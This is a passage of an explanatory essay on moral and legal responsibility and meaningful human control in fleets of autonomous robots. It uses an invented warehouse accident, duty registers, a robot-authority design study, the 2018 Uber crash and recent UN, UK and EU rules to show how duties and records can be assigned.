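# Responsibility and human control in fleets of autonomous robots

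## What an autonomous fleet is and what responsibility and control mean for it

An autonomous fleet is a group of robots that work without step-by-step human direction and coordinate their actions, either through a central program or by exchanging messages with each other. Examples include driverless taxis, carts that carry goods between shelves and workstations in warehouses and factories, and drones that fly together on one mission. When a fleet injures someone, an investigator must determine which machines, companies and people contributed, and whether a person could have stepped in. Both questions are harder for a fleet than for a single robot, mostly because a fleet has many parts and the relations between them change often.

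### The parts of a fleet

The robots sense their surroundings, move, and make local decisions such as when to brake. Many fleets also have a planner, a program that assigns jobs and routes so that two robots do not head for the same shelf. It decides, for example, which robot fetches a pallet. A fleet may also have a governance layer, software that applies the fleet's rules, such as which robots may enter an aisle.

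Supervisors monitor the fleet and respond to its alerts, often for many robots at once. Some give remote assistance by answering a robot's question or suggesting a path from a distance, without driving it. Vendors supply the robots and software, and an operator, usually another company, runs the fleet on its site. A principal is anyone or anything in this arrangement that can issue or withhold a command and to which the fleet's rules can assign a duty. It can be a robot, a planner, a person or a company.

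Many of a governance layer's actions are institutional, meaning that they change what a member of the fleet may or must do without involving any movement themselves. For example, the layer may suspend a cart that has reported a failing brake, transfer the job of watching an aisle from one robot to another, or close a loading bay to traffic while people work there. Such an action can determine whether a robot stops for a person an hour later.

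Miller (2025) argues in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* that existing and near-future robots do not properly occupy institutional roles. Such roles carry rights and duties, many of them moral, like a police officer's right to arrest an offender, and present robots cannot recognise moral considerations or act on them. On this view, a fleet can still give a robot a task with a rule attached, but a human has to answer for the assignment.

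Coordination also makes the cause of a failure harder to find. If a robot working alone drops a load, an investigator can start by looking for a defect in that machine. In a fleet, the robots' combined behavior may be dangerous even if each one works as its vendor specified, or the robot that should have prevented the harm may have lost that task shortly before. The number of companies involved adds to the difficulty. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) lists the parties behind a single automated car: a driver, a carmaker, a supplier of digital systems, a developer of the machine learning, other drivers whose data feed it, and agencies for standards, traffic and licensing. A fleet has such a chain of parties behind each robot, and the robots also form and break links with each other as they work.

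### An accident in a warehouse

An invented accident illustrates these difficulties. Carts A and B, from different vendors, each decide to push the same pallet, and either push alone would tip it onto a worker. Cart C receives an order to push the pallet too, but a locked gate stops it. The robot that holds the fleet's monitor role must halt the aisle when a person enters. Twenty minutes earlier, the governance layer moved that role from robot M to robot N after three fault reports against M. N does not issue a halt. The human supervisor sees the alert 90 seconds late, and the pallet falls on the worker.

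M may have been faulty. N may have missed the worker, or may never have received notice of its new role. It is also unclear whether a supervisor who looked at the alert immediately could have overridden the carts (stopped or redirected them) in time to matter. To settle any of these questions, an investigator would need the fleet's record, which is the stored evidence of what its members sensed, decided, communicated and did.

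### Involvement, culpability, liability and prevention

"Who was responsible?" can mean at least four things here, and the answers differ.

Involvement is causal contribution to the outcome, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Carts A and B were both involved. Under the everyday test for causation, an act causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Here that test gives the absurd result that neither cart caused anything, because either push alone would have tipped the pallet. A graded measure, the degree of responsibility, handles such cases better. Cart C had its order but never touched the pallet, so it was not involved. N's silence counts as a contribution only if a halt would have stopped the carts in time.

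Culpability here means a breach of duty together with a causal contribution. A cart can be involved without being culpable if it broke no duty that anyone had declared for it. Philosophers normally require more. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci define culpability as blameworthiness for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control, and a cart has none of these in the sense they mean. Calling robot N culpable is therefore shorthand for saying that a duty was not met at that point in the fleet. Any blame belongs with whoever built N, gave it the role or failed to check that it could do the job.

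Legal liability determines who must pay or face punishment, and someone can be liable without being at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that strict liability (liability without proof of fault) requires only a fairly simple causal connection, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court might therefore order the warehouse operator to compensate the worker without finding that anybody did wrong.

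People also have a duty to prevent harm, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility. It applies before anything goes wrong, and even if nothing does. Somebody ought to have made sure that the transfer from M to N worked and that a supervisor could respond to an alert quickly enough. Liability is a poor substitute for this duty. The order to cart C was as dangerous as anything else in the warehouse, but C injured no one, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that liability schemes don't penalize risky conduct unless harm can be proved. They add that liability may put little pressure on a company rich enough to pay any fine.

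### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) named the worry that nobody may be responsible for what a machine does. He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means that people are responsible for an act only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

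Machines that learn while they work disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores images of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each crossing was, and uses these records to steer. The rover falls into a hole that the operator never commanded it to enter. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and that the decision was based on data the rover gathered after landing. Neither had enough control over the rover to be blamed fairly. Matthias concludes that society must either do without such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

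One of his examples, a controller for 16 elevators in a 90-floor tower, comes close to a fleet. The controller has to keep learning as traffic changes, for instance when a week-long conference draws people to floor 34. It learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works and not merely defects. It also works too fast and handles too many variables for a human to supervise it in real time. This obstacle to supervision does not depend on learning, so it applies to warehouse carts and drone groups with fixed programs too.

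In a footnote, Matthias partly concedes a weakness in this argument, which is that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take this point much further. They argue that a manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour may be culpable for that decision, even if she has little control over the crash itself. Unpredictability excuses people from blame for a particular movement of the machine, but not for choosing to rely on a machine they knew was unpredictable.

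Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also doubt that learning is the main source of the trouble. Long before computers, corporations and bureaucracies produced outcomes for which no individual was to blame, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. The warehouse accident could have happened even if none of the carts had learned anything.

They replace the single gap with four. A culpability gap occurs when people act wrongly but each has a legitimate excuse, because none of them could reasonably have foreseen or avoided the outcome. The engineers at A's vendor and at B's might each say that they knew nothing about the other's cart. A moral accountability gap occurs when people can no longer explain their actions to others. Their example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with a machine's help. A supervisor who cannot tell the injured worker why the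 aisle stayed open would be in much the same position.

A public accountability gap concerns public bodies, which owe explanations to a forum that can question and judge them. Software shifts discretion from officials to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors whose work the public rarely sees. A city that had to rely on a robotaxi company to explain a crash would face this gap. The active responsibility gap arises earlier, when designers, managers and users do not realise that preventing harm is their job, or realise it but lack the skill or motivation to do it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention soldiers who know the law but misuse a new weapon system because they had too little training and were under pressure from their superiors.

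Separating the gaps matters because a remedy for one may leave the others open. No-fault compensation pays the worker but doesn't explain what happened. More transparent software would help with explanation, though Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider it neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, since a very complex system may be understandable only after the event, and only to a few specialists with plenty of time.

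Other philosophers deny that there is much of a problem. Simpson and Müller, whose 2016 argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that nobody will be to blame for some accidents with autonomous machines. They reply that society already tolerates such accidents, as when a bridge collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions. They consider a technology acceptable if it lowers the total risk, keeps the risk to each affected person as small as possible, and meets a failure tolerance "as low as technologically feasible". *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a Cambridge book chapter, likewise argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that such a gap need not be a problem. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the dispute to an older one about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions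 such as resentment and blame.

The bridge comparison has some force, but it assumes settled standards of care, which engineers have for bridges but which are missing for AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that it is disputed whether anyone can set such standards for AI in the same way. They also object that a threshold defined by technical feasibility leaves the decision to experts, who may honestly find that nobody is to blame when an informed outsider would disagree. For fleets the objection looks right because, unlike a bridge, a fleet can reassign tasks among its robots minutes before a failure.

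The sceptics' point about novelty is still useful, because if the gap comes largely from many hands, the old remedies (assigning duties beforehand, keeping evidence) should close part of it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the present concept defective and proposing to split it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. A division like this suits fleets well, because better records can help when nobody knows who contributed to an accident, but not when nobody had the power to prevent it.

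### Meaningful human control

The most developed answer to the gap is the idea of meaningful human control, which came out of arguments about weapons. In 2012 a US Department of Defense directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, call it arguably the first official reference to human control, although the United States avoided the word "control" because it might suggest constant human input. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British organisation Article 36, made a stricter demand for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It named three requirements: the operator must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; a human must start the attack with a positive action; and the people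 who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The paper warned that control stops being meaningful if a system carries out several attacks that each need timely consideration, a difficulty that anyone supervising a fleet also has.

The phrase came into wide use before people agreed on what it meant. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, noted that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over each attack, over a weapon's critical functions or over the whole system. States are still negotiating, and the draft before a UN expert group now uses the wording "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March 2026. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate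 on the basis of the group's text, and a review conference in November 2026 is due to consider what comes next. The same ambiguity arises in the warehouse. Control over each push is hardly practicable, and control over the whole fleet may amount to no more than an on-off switch. Control over the assignment of the monitor role falls between the two.

Some civil regulators have taken a different approach from the military. Firlej and Taeihagh contrast the Pentagon's directive with AV 3.0, a US Department of Transportation document that no longer treated a human driver as necessary. They distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which is the trust people can place in the machine's performance. A fleet usually needs both, since nobody can approve every movement of every cart.

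Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to say what makes human control meaningful in any field. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person may influence some parts of a process but not the important ones, or may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light goes on. Even someone with causal power may be unable to respond in the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do. Their alternative draws on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people control an action in the morally relevant sense if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend that mechanism to include machines and organisations, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

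The tracking condition requires a system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The name comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if it is true, and they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. A warehouse fleet tracks the presence of people if, across a wide range of situations, it would halt the aisle if a person were there and would not register a person if the aisle were empty. Good past results do not prove that a fleet does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but was found on examination to be detecting snow in the background. Similarly, a monitor robot that responded to reflective vests rather than people would pass every test with staff in uniform but miss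 a visitor in a coat.

Tracking also requires the system to act on the reasons that the facts give rise to. Cameras that detect a worker are no use if the carts keep moving. The warehouse fleet failed this condition because the carts pushed even though a person was in danger, which is about as strong a reason to stop as there is. The condition applies to the whole arrangement of people and machines, so N need not understand why a life matters more than a late pallet. The reasons need not be those of the supervisor on duty. They may come from designers or legislators, and people can disagree about which ones count. This also means that a fleet can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose.

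The tracing condition, as stated in *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), requires that what a system does, can do and may bring about be traceable to at least one person who designs or deals with it and who properly understands it in both technical and moral terms. The underlying idea is older than robots. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving.

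When several companies run a fleet together, an operator could satisfy "at least one" on paper by naming a single supervisor, who would then take the blame for vendors, planners and managers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues guard against this by also requiring that a person's responsibility be commensurate with that person's ability and authority to control the system. They report the complaint that meaningful human control is ill-defined and gives designers little concrete guidance, so they set out to turn the two conditions into properties that engineers can work with. Under the requirement of commensurate responsibility, the 90-second delay in the accident counts against the supervisor if he ignored the alert, but much less if it reached him among dozens of others or if he had no command that could stop the carts.

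Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case from aviation. Collision avoidance systems coordinate aircraft that come dangerously close, and pilots normally defer to them in a split-second emergency. A pilot who has no good option at that moment may still be responsible for not checking, before the flight, whether the equipment would let him do what he ought to do. But a pilot cannot check everything personally, so engineers and inspectors share this responsibility, and designers have to make the check feasible. In a fleet, what needs checking can change during the shift. A supervisor who confirmed at the start that M was watching the aisle would have been right, but that information became outdated when the governance layer transferred the task to N twenty minutes before the accident. Whether the supervisor could have known about N depends on whether the designers made the governance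 layer report such transfers to a person, and on whether anyone was assigned to confirm that N could do the work.

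## Fixing who owes which duty before the fleet runs

Before the first shift, an operator can draw up a duty register, a table with one row for each obligation in the fleet. It records, for example, who has to confirm that a robot is fit for a new role. Investigators need the register after an accident to establish whether anyone breached a duty. Even without an accident, drawing it up shows which duties nobody holds and which ones nobody could fulfil.

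### Writing a duty register

Each row first names the principal that owes the duty, then states the duty. The duty should be an act that an outsider can check, such as halting an aisle, because someone could argue that almost any conduct meets a duty to "ensure safety". Next come the trigger, which is the event that brings the duty into effect, and the time limit, which runs from that event. The row then lists the principal's authority, meaning the commands it may give or refuse to comply with the duty. The last entry is the person who has to answer if the principal fails. For a robot or a planner, this is someone at the vendor or the operator.

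Four rows for the warehouse might look like this. The time limits are invented, and a real operator would calculate them from walking speeds and braking distances.

| Principal | Duty | Trigger | Time limit | Authority | Person answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | Claim the load so that no other cart pushes it, and push only if nobody is where it could fall | A decision or an order to push | Before the push begins | May refuse any order to push | Head of product safety at A's vendor |
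| Holder of the monitor role (robot M, later robot N) | Halt the aisle | A person enters | 0.5 seconds | A halt command that every cart must obey | The operator's site safety manager, who approves robots for the role |
| Governance layer | Move the monitor role only to a robot that has passed a check and accepted the role, or else close the aisle | A decision to replace the monitor | Before the old monitor stops watching | May suspend robots, move roles and close aisles | The operator's fleet engineer, who approves the transfer rules |
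| Supervisor | Look at the alert, and stop the aisle if a person is near a moving cart | An alert on the screen | 10 seconds | A stop command for the aisle | The supervisor, or the shift manager if more than three alerts were open |

Cart B would have the same row as cart A, except that the last column would name someone from cart B's vendor. Under these rows, a cart that pushed a load towards an occupied spot would have breached its duty, whatever the other cart was doing. Without them, each vendor could truthfully say that its cart had broken no rule.

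The monitor's duty belongs to the role, so it passed from M to N with the role. The governance layer's row covers the moment of transfer, when both robots can easily be off duty at once. M keeps watching until N accepts the role, and the aisle closes if M is too faulty to keep watching. If N never received notice of its new role, the governance layer breached its duty, and the fleet engineer has to answer for that. If N accepted the role and then missed the worker, the site safety manager answers for having approved N.

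The supervisor's 90-second delay breaches a ten-second limit. But if a worker can walk from the aisle's entrance to the pallet in four seconds, even a supervisor who meets the limit by responding in nine would be too late to prevent the injury. The breach may then have contributed nothing to the injury, in which case it does not make the supervisor culpable. An operator who notices this while filling in the table will see that the monitor's halt has to be reliable enough without the supervisor.

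Something in the fleet ordered cart C to push a pallet that two other carts were going to push, and none of the four rows forbids such an order. A fifth row could require the planner never to assign the same load twice.

Whoever writes the register chooses the duties and how strict each one is, and that strictness can change the verdict on an accident. An operator who writes it alone may be tempted to give the hardest duties to the vendors or to the person at the screen, so it is safer if the vendors agree to their rows in the contract.

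### Matching responsibility to ability and authority

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the conditions for meaningful human control into four properties, which can be used to check the entries in a register.

One property is an explicit moral operational design domain. Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the conditions, such as road types and weather, in which an automated system is meant to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues widen it to include what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. For example, a cart's moral domain should exclude pushing a pallet while someone stands behind the pallet, even though the cart is able to do so. Engineers can enforce some of these limits with virtual fences or with software like the flight controls that block commands that would take an aircraft outside its safe range. Moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree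 about them, so a person has to be able to decide when the system should depart from its domain.

Another property is that people and machines have compatible representations of the task, of their roles and of each other's limits. For example, a car is dangerous if its driver believes the software is in control while the software assigns control to the driver. The warehouse has the same problem if the governance layer lists N as an aisle's monitor but N's own memory doesn't include that role, because every screen then shows a monitor for the aisle when nothing is monitoring it.

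The property that matters most for a register is commensurate responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take over a rule from earlier work by Flemisch and others on human-machine systems, which can be put as an inequality:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Anyone responsible for a task should have the authority to carry it out, and anyone with that authority should have the ability to use it. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. A driver has little ability to control a car that has no steering wheel or gives its warning at the last second. Final authority on paper is not enough. A driver who never drives loses practice, and a manager who approves every hiring recommendation from a machine is hardly making the decision. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat responsibility as something only humans can have, so every row for a robot needs a person at the end.

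Applying the rule to the table shows a problem with cart A. The head of product safety at A's vendor can change the cart's software, but a cart can claim a load only if the warehouse has a shared list of claims. If the operator runs that list and it fails, she is answerable for something she can't control. Either the operator has to take over that part of the duty, or the vendor has to build a cart that does not push when the list is unavailable.

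The remaining property requires explicit links between what the machines do and what responsible people decided. An engineer who decides that three fault reports are enough to replace a monitor must know that this choice affects who protects people in the aisle. An investigator who starts from the injury must be able to find the engineer's decision, so the fleet has to record such human decisions along with its own.

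Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed these properties through structured brainstorming among engineers, designers and philosophers. They illustrated the properties with an automated car and a hiring system but did not test them. They consider all four necessary but not sufficient, and say each is a matter of degree, with no general threshold for how much is enough. Much of the case for the rule about ability and authority comes from accidents in which it was broken.

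### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She named this after the crumple zone of a car, which deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

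The same issue arose for self-driving cars on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. When it calculated that a collision was imminent, it waited one more second before responding, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking in automated mode, and had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier.

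The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. The safety board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective supervision of operators and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

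The operator was the only person prosecuted. She was partly responsible, since she could have put down the phone and had the authority to brake. But Uber relied on one person to stay alert for long periods in a car where she rarely had to intervene, which people do badly, and it gave her almost no warning when she did. A register for these test cars would have needed rows for the decisions to delay braking and to remove the second operator, with the names of the people who approved them.

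### How authority passes between robots

Robots in a fleet also ask one another for help, so a register has to specify which of them may ask for what. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for this, and its first rule is that the fleet treats each robot as exactly one principal. A robot may contain separate programs for planning, movement and communication, but none of them may make agreements with other robots on its own. Otherwise an investigator would have to find out which program accepted a request before asking who was responsible for it.

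A shared registry lists what each robot offers to the others. In one example, a delivery robot reaches a secured door it cannot open. It finds a robot in the registry that can open the door and sends it a request. The second robot checks its own rules, how far it trusts the first robot and whether it is free. It may then accept, defer, negotiate or refuse. If it accepts, it opens the door under its own rules and reports the result. The first robot can specify what it needs but not how the second robot should do it.

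Qin and colleagues separate four kinds of authority that a simple order would combine. Request authority is permission to ask. Execution authority is permission to carry out the request, and it depends on the receiving robot, which may refuse even when the other robot was allowed to ask. Override authority determines whether the request can take priority over the receiving robot's current work. It can be absent, give mild priority, force an interruption or apply only in emergencies. Audit authority determines whether the request and its execution must be recorded, and whether that record is the robot's own, the fleet's or one that people can see. In the door example, the delivery robot may ask and the other robot may open the door, but the request cannot override other work, and both robots' actions must be recorded.

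Authority does not pass down a chain of requests. If robot *i* may ask robot *j* for act *e*₁, and *j* may ask robot *k* for act *e*₂, it does not follow that *i* may ask *k* for *e*₂:

request(*i*, *j*, *e*₁) ∧ request(*j*, *k*, *e*₂) ⇏ request(*i*, *k*, *e*₂)

Each link in the chain has to be permissible by itself, because trust between robots is limited in scope. A robot may trust another to open doors during one job without trusting it to work close to people. If authority passed down the chain, any robot with a well-connected partner could command robots that had never agreed to take its orders. In the warehouse, a planner may tell cart A to clear an aisle, and A may ask cart C for help, but this would not give the planner the right to order C to push a pallet.

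The rule has a loophole, however. If *k* checks only whether it trusts *j*, then *i* can use *j* to get *k* to do something it would have refused to do for *i* directly. Computer security experts call this the confused deputy problem. To close the loophole, each request would have to name the robot that started the chain, and *k* would have to take that robot into account.

Two other rules matter for safety. A failure creates no new authority, so a robot trying to work around a broken gripper cannot give itself extra powers. Withdrawing a robot's authority takes effect only at its next request, so suspending a cart in the middle of a push would not stop the push. The warehouse would need a separate emergency command to stop it.

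The design would not by itself have prevented the warehouse accident either. Carts A and B each decided to push, so there may have been no request between them for the fleet to check. Qin and colleagues queue the less urgent request when two jobs need the same robot, but the carts were competing for a pallet. They concede that robots carrying an object together are hard to fit into the model, because each must react to the other's grip within milliseconds, which is much less time than it takes to send and accept a request.

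### Testing the design in simulation

Qin and colleagues tested the design with four simulated robots: one for deliveries, one for doors, one for inspection and one for heavy loads. They wrote five scenarios, including a delivery through a locked door, a failing gripper and several jobs that compete for the same robots. They ran each scenario 20 times with their design and 20 times with each of two alternatives, for a total of 300 runs. In one alternative, a central controller made all the decisions, and in the other, each robot contained four separate agents that dealt directly with agents in other robots.

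The main measure, governance locality, is the share of decisions for which the record shows a single robot or supervisor as the decision-maker. The new design scored 0.94, the central controller 0.69 and the divided robots 0.53. Qin and colleagues also report effect sizes, which express the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Anything above 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The effect size for governance locality was 2.91 against the central controller and 4.88 against the divided robots. The abstract wrongly reports 4.88 for a different measure, the share of failures that the robots resolved without involving the rest of the fleet or a human. The effect sizes for that measure in the detailed results are much smaller, at 1.44 and 0.48.

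| Measure | New design | Central controller | Divided robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| Conflicts over authority per run | 1.04 | 3.79 | 8.11 |
| Actions per run despite a failed rule check | 0.40 | 1.66 | 3.34 |
| Runs that needed the fleet supervisor | 14% | 32% | 19% |
| Time to reassign a job or pass it to the next level after a failure | 3.01 s | 2.07 s | 5.18 s |

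The central controller completed as many jobs as the new design and reassigned them faster, so any benefit of the new design comes from how clearly it assigns decisions. The new design did better in larger simulated fleets, completing 88% of jobs with 16 robots, compared with 81% for the central controller.

These results are weaker evidence than the effect sizes suggest. Qin and colleagues built both alternatives themselves, which they call the most important limitation of their study. They also acknowledge that their architecture guarantees a high score for governance locality, the main measure, because it allows only one principal per robot. A further experiment in the paper confirms this. When they removed four components in turn, including the trust checks and the shared registry, governance locality stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 each time, even though removing the registry cut the completion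 rate from 95% to 46%.

The scoring is also harsh on the central controller. In a worked example, the record names the controller as the decision-maker for seven of ten decisions. Qin and colleagues count all seven as wrong because the controller hides which robot made the request or commitment. But they designed this alternative to give its robots no authority of their own, so the record was correct to name the controller if it really made the decisions.

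The figures for failures are inconsistent too. According to the text, every failure goes straight to a human without the layered recovery system, so the share that robots resolve among themselves should fall to about zero. The reported share instead rises from 0.90 to 0.97. The simulation also left out physics and sensor errors, and no messages were lost, although a lost message is one of the likelier explanations for N's silence.

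The test does support the modest claim that a fleet with one principal per robot produces records in which it is easier to see who decided. But naming a robot fills only the first column of the register. Qin and colleagues provide for human supervisors of single robots and of the whole fleet, but their design does not determine which company answers for a robot's decisions. They also accept that a single commander may be preferable in military operations or after a building collapse, where checking every request could take too long. This limits the design's use for some drone groups.

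### Whom the law makes answerable

The law determines part of the last column, whether or not the companies agree. For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems places the main duties on the manufacturer. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, but not warehouse carts or drones. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report how it performs on the road. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. A Japanese delegate explained, in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the regulation relies more on these processes and the manufacturer's documented safety argument than on tests with fixed pass marks. Manufacturers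 therefore write many of their own detailed duties, which auditors check.

A UN forum approved the regulation in June 2026, but it was not yet in force in December 2026. The official notice, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, gives the countries in a 1958 agreement on vehicle rules six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force when that period ends in late January 2027. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quoted a UN official who also expected January 2027, but UN News expected entry into force in "roughly one month". The United States, Canada and China backed a parallel text under a 1998 agreement, which does not oblige countries to accept each other's approvals.

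The division of duties between the manufacturer and the company that runs a robotaxi service is less settled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed amendments in October 2026 that would separate design responsibilities from operational ones and require a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and final drafts are due by January 2029. British officials asked what a vehicle should do when expected remote support does not arrive. They also considered letting suppliers obtain approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle, but warned that this could make legal responsibility unclear.

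Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides these roles. Each self-driving vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If a vehicle travels without anyone in charge on board, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems. A person in charge on board is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. This immunity directly remedies the moral crumple zone, although it does not cover every duty of a driver. Companies commit an offence if they withhold certain safety information from the regulator. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has announced the full authorisation regime for the second half of 2027, so these roles had not yet taken full effect in December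 2026.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks, supply instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This oversight requirement resembles the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability, and a warehouse operator could not meet it by putting an untrained supervisor in front of a screen. A deployer can also become a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. An operator who rewrites the governance layer's rules for transferring safety roles should first check whether the change would count as a substantial modification.

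The Act covers fleets unevenly. Road vehicles and civil drones are largely exempt from its high-risk duties because they have their own safety laws. As passed in 2024, the Act treats the AI in a warehouse cart as high-risk if it serves as a safety component and an outside body must assess the cart before sale. None of these duties applied in December 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under EU safety law.

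The new EU Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product injures someone. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but not that the producer was careless. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so it covers the makers of the planner and the governance layer as well as the cart vendors. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original producer's control takes on a producer's liability. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that work together with it. This helps the injured worker, because neither vendor can assume that its cart will be judged in isolation. If both vendors are liable for the injury because their carts were defective, the worker can claim the full amount from either.

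Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older carts stay under the 1985 directive, so a fleet with machines of different ages can fall under both.

Under the new rules, once the worker has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the producer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, with protection for trade secrets. If the producer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the producer has to prove that it was not. Courts can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the worker, who must still show that the defect or causal link is likely. A vendor that agreed to its rows in the duty register could have to hand over the register too,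 including any duty that its cart failed to meet.

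## Deciding what the fleet must record

An investigator can use the duty register to find out what each principal in the fleet should have done, but she needs the record to find out what each of them did. The record contains only what somebody chose to store before the accident, and the best way to choose is to start from the questions she will ask afterwards.

### From the investigator's questions to the fields

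Nine fields are enough to answer most questions about a single action or decision. Each entry should record which robot, program or person acted, the time, the inputs used, the command, the intended effect, and whether that effect occurred. It should also record the software version, the rules in force, and what any person involved saw and did.

Suppose the governance layer moved the monitor role from M to N at 14:00 and the pallet fell at 14:20. The entry for the transfer would name the governance layer as the author and list the three fault reports against M as the inputs. It would record the command to move the role to N and the intended effect, that N watches the aisle from then on. The next field would hold N's acceptance, or stay empty if N never replied. The entry would also give the rule in force, "replace a monitor after three fault reports", and the name of the fleet engineer who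 approved it.

With this entry, an investigator can work out why the role moved. She can feed the same reports into the same version of the software, under the same rule, and check whether it reaches the same decision. If the software uses random numbers, she also needs the value they started from. This is stronger evidence than the software's own written explanation, which may not match the calculation behind the decision. She can also examine the reports. If all three came from one cart with a dirty camera, M may have been working properly.

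| Question about the accident | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Did carts A and B both push? | Each cart's command, and the force and movement that followed |
| Did either cart have information about the other's push? | The inputs each cart acted on, including any list of claimed loads |
| What ordered cart C to push, and why did it not do so? | The author of the order, the absence of movement, and the state of the gate |
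| Why did the monitor role move from M to N? | The three fault reports, the rule in force and the software version |
| Did N take over the role? | N's receipt of the notice and its acceptance |
| Did N detect the worker? | N's camera images, and what its software detected in them |
| Could the supervisor have stopped the carts? | When the alert arose, reached the screen and was open in front of him, and which commands he had |

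Cart C was ordered to push but did not, which is why the fleet should store each command separately from its effect. An investigator who had only the commands would wrongly count C among the carts that pushed, and one who had only the movements would miss a dangerous order.

The fleet must record several timestamps to explain the supervisor's 90-second delay, because the alert may have spent most of that time in a slow network, behind another window on the screen, or in plain view. It must also record how many alerts were open, because that number determines who is responsible for the delay under the duty register.

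### Recorders built for one machine

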